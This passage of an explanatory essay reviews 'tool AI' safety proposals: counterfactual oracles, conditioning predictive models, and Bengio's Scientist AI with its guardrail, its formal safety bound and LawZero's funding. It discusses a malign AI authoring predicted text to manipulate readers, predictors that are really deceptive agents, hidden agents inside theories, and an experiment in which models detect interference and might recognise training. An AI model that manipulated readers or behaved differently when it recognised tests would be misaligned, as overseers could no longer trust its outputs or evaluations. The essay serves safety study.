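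Splitting a longer answer between two such oracles brings the danger back. Choosing among 1,024 possible answers takes ten binary digits, and if each oracle supplied five, together they could spell out a harmful message that neither could send alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore wanted people to verify and reward each part before asking for the next.

Neither design deals with Tallinn's master program. An investment firm could connect a counterfactual oracle to software that trades on every published forecast, and the combination would be an agent even though the oracle's reward would not depend on the trades.

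### Predicting a useful document

A language model trained only to predict text offers another way to get a plan. The user describes a document that they would like to read, and the model predicts what it would say. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this approach in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). "Conditioning" means telling the model to assume that something is true and asking what follows. A health ministry that wanted a plan to end malaria might use it like this:

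1. The ministry writes the title page of a report by experienced malaria researchers, dated a few years from now, along with a sentence saying that their plan succeeded in three provinces.
2. The model estimates which words are likely to come next, given that such a report exists.
3. It writes out one likely continuation, and officials read it.

The model writes what researchers would probably write, so nobody has to design a function that scores plans, and the model doesn't choose its words for their effect on the officials. Researchers already know how to explain a plan to other people, so imitating them partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that a program can explain a complicated plan only by predicting how its reader will react. The approach also resembles Taylor's quantilizer, because the plan comes from the range of things people might propose rather than from the very top of a ranking.

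However, the author of the predicted document might be an AI rather than a person. If the model assigns some probability to a dangerous AI already writing text somewhere, that AI is a possible author of the report. The model would then predict what such an AI would say, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry with Shane Legg in 2008.

The risk depends on how much the user asks for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a 1% chance that such an AI exists. If it does, it has a 50% chance of producing the document, and otherwise only people can produce it.

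| Document | Chance that people produce it, if no such AI exists | Chance that the author is the AI, given that the document exists |
|---|---|---|
| A good summary of existing research | 50% | 1% |
| A major breakthrough | 0.5% | 50% |
| Something far beyond current science | 0.005% | 99% |

The model's estimate of the chance that the AI exists is the same in every row. The AI becomes the more likely author only because people become less likely to have written the document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term "simulation risk" for the danger that the predicted text is unsafe, and argues that asking for more always increases this risk because the user has to assume something less likely. The method is therefore least safe for the kind of drastic plan that Yudkowsky thought the world needed.

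Hubinger and colleagues replied that most of the precautions they discuss reduce this risk without adding others. They also argued that conditioning could do much better than waiting and hoping, as long as the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. For example, if there is a 20% chance that researchers will solve some safety problem and a 1% chance that a malign AI will publish a convincing fake, a model asked for the published solution would predict a genuine one about 95% of the time. If the chance of a fake were 40%, it would predict a genuine one only a third of the time.

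The problem has become less hypothetical since 2023. After OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, there is good reason to expect that an impressive new proof is the work of a machine, so a model predicting such a proof may imitate a machine. That machine need not be malign, but the user can no longer assume that the model is imitating a human expert.

The approach also assumes that the model is only a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues listed as a separate risk that it might instead be a deceptive agent. Commercial models trained with ratings and rewards no longer fit the assumption, and a loop like Tallinn's would turn even a pure predictor into an agent.

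### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI systems can pick up dangerous goals both by learning to maximise a reward and by learning to imitate people. They proposed a system called Scientist AI that would do neither, and would learn only to explain its data. Its world model would generate theories, and its inference machine would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

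They describe the calculation in words. In symbols, with T for a theory, D for the data, X for a question and Y for a possible answer, it has two steps:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length(T))

P(Y | X, D) = Σ{T} P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The first line gives each theory a weight, which is higher if the theory makes the data likely and, as in AIXI, halves with each extra bit of the theory's length. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) The second line multiplies each theory's probability for the answer by the theory's weight and adds up the results.

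Suppose a water company asks whether a new pipe lining will make its customers ill. Two theories fit the data equally well. In one, the metal in the lining stays where it is, and the chance of illness is 1%. In the other, the metal slowly leaks into the water, and the chance is 90%. The first theory is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight, 80% against 20%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90% = 18.8%. A program that kept only the theory with the most weight would report 1%.

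Bengio's Scientist AI computes only the probability that a statement is true. It leaves out the step in which AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, and it doesn't compute a policy, unlike the tool that Karnofsky based on AIXI in 2012.

This difference matters for Yudkowsky's most serious objection to Karnofsky's version, that AIXI's equation refers only to what AIXI senses, not to the outside world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposed rewriting the training data to separate facts from reports. "The clinics reported 40 flu cases" would be a record of a report, while "Forty people had flu" would be a claim about the world, which the program treats as a possible cause of the report. A mayor could then ask how many people had flu, and closing the clinics would reduce the number of reports without reducing the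 number she asked about.

For this to work, the program has to understand a claim about the world the way people do. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many different reports more simply than a separate explanation for each. They say this premise still needs to be validated. They also haven't completed an algorithm for rewriting the data.

### Checking what agents want to do

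Bengio hoped that scientists would use the system for research, but he also wanted it to serve as a guardrail, a check on AI agents that other people build. In the 2025 proposal, the check has three steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI lists the plausible interpretations of the safety rules.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rules under at least one of these interpretations.
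3. If the probability is above a limit that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose an agent working for the health ministry wants to drain the wetlands where several villages fish, and the rules forbid "serious harm to local people". That phrase might cover only health, or it might also cover livelihoods. If a guardrail assigned the wider meaning a 30% chance of being right, and its limit was a 5% chance of breaking the rules, it would block the plan. The ministry doesn't have to define harm perfectly, but somebody still has to write a rule that could plausibly cover fishing. The same limitation applied to Yudkowsky's example of the grandmother and her music collection.

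By 2026 Bengio's team had added a similar check on the predictor's own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the odds of a specified disaster if it releases the answer with the odds if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the odds would grow about tenfold, and a strict limit would block it.

The team also changed how it handles forecasts that affect what they predict. The 2025 paper suggested asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, much like Armstrong's oracle. In the 2026 version, the system looks for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it, which for the fictional company is 10.5. Sometimes more than one forecast fits, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software with written rules, which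 can include a rule to prefer the least harmful forecast. That software chooses an answer for its effect on the world, which is what Yudkowsky worried about, but people can read the rule it follows.

### Could the predictor develop goals of its own?

Bengio and colleagues gave a formal argument that the predictor is unlikely to turn out dangerous. A dangerous predictor, by their definition, is one that would still raise the odds of a specified disaster beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Their theorem is:

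probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group predictors by how far each is from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because a disaster would take many wrong answers that all fit together, and chance rarely produces such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts that C has a limit, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. I find the argument about R plausible for a disaster that needs hundreds of coordinated mistakes, but it barely applies to one that needs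 only a single wrong answer about a virus. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or people who misuse correct answers.

A related worry is that one of the theories might contain a hidden agent with its own agenda. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that describing the agent would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would cut the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. They still wanted more research, and in 2026 they conceded that a network might encode beliefs that it cannot put into words. Nobody could check those beliefs by reading the network's explanations.

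### Loops, competition and scale

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accepted that a loop like Tallinn's master program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. They proposed having another copy of Scientist AI block dangerous questions and answers, but said no technical solution would be enough without laws and international treaties. The 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor, not any agent people build around it.

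They also expected competition between companies and between countries to favour agents. The guardrail partly answers this, because a company could keep its agent and add the check. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it could be expensive, and a company in a hurry might switch it off. Their other reply was that governments would find it easier to agree on limits if people could get most of the benefits of AI without agents.

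Scientist AI is a better answer to Gwern's claim that agents learn faster because they choose what to study. It can recommend the experiment that should remove the most uncertainty, for people to carry out. In the new glue example, a chemist who followed its suggestions would still need only about ten tests, the same number as a robot, though the robot might finish them sooner.

It is still uncertain whether the system can scale. An exact answer would require adding up every possible theory, so both parts have to use neural networks that approximate the calculation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of the leading AI models. They argued that more computing power would bring the system closer to the one correct answer, and that it could practise on examples generated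 by its own world model, so it would not run out of data. Their argument doesn't establish how much computing power the system would need to compete with a commercial model, or whether anyone can afford it.

### LawZero's work so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since secured about C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*), with Canada contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*). LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing facilities in Canada.

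LawZero's published work is mostly theory. It announced the formal safety argument in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, and has also published a non-technical overview of the design. One experiment that LawZero lists among its research tested whether existing language models could tell when researchers had interfered with their internal calculations. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them easily detected the interference and found the sentence where it had happened, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggested that a model might use such signals to recognise that it was being trained. That possibility matters to anyone who relies on tests of a model's behaviour, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

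Other researchers have begun to fit the design into larger safety systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, a Scientist AI forecasts the consequences, and independent checks and operating controls cover the rest of the system. Karnofsky imagined a larger role for a tool AGI, which was supposed to replace the agent.

### Tool AI as public policy

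In 2012, Karnofsky suggested security measures against unsafe agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed a public policy counterpart in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argued that governments should prevent companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, and that developers should concentrate on tools that people control. He also wanted legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

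Bengio and colleagues had made a similar argument about design. They described agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals, and claimed that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of AI. But Bengio's guardrail would allow companies to keep using agents, while Aguirre's rules would prevent them from building the most powerful ones. Bengio also wants companies, governments and the staff of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

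A policy of this kind addresses the commercial objection, because a company can't lose customers to a rival's agent if the law forbids both from selling one. It is harder to enforce against the master program. Inspectors can find a large data centre, and a limit on computing power would restrict how capable a model becomes. But the loop that turns a permitted model into an agent may run on a customer's own computer, so the law would have to cover what customers do with a model as well as what companies sell.
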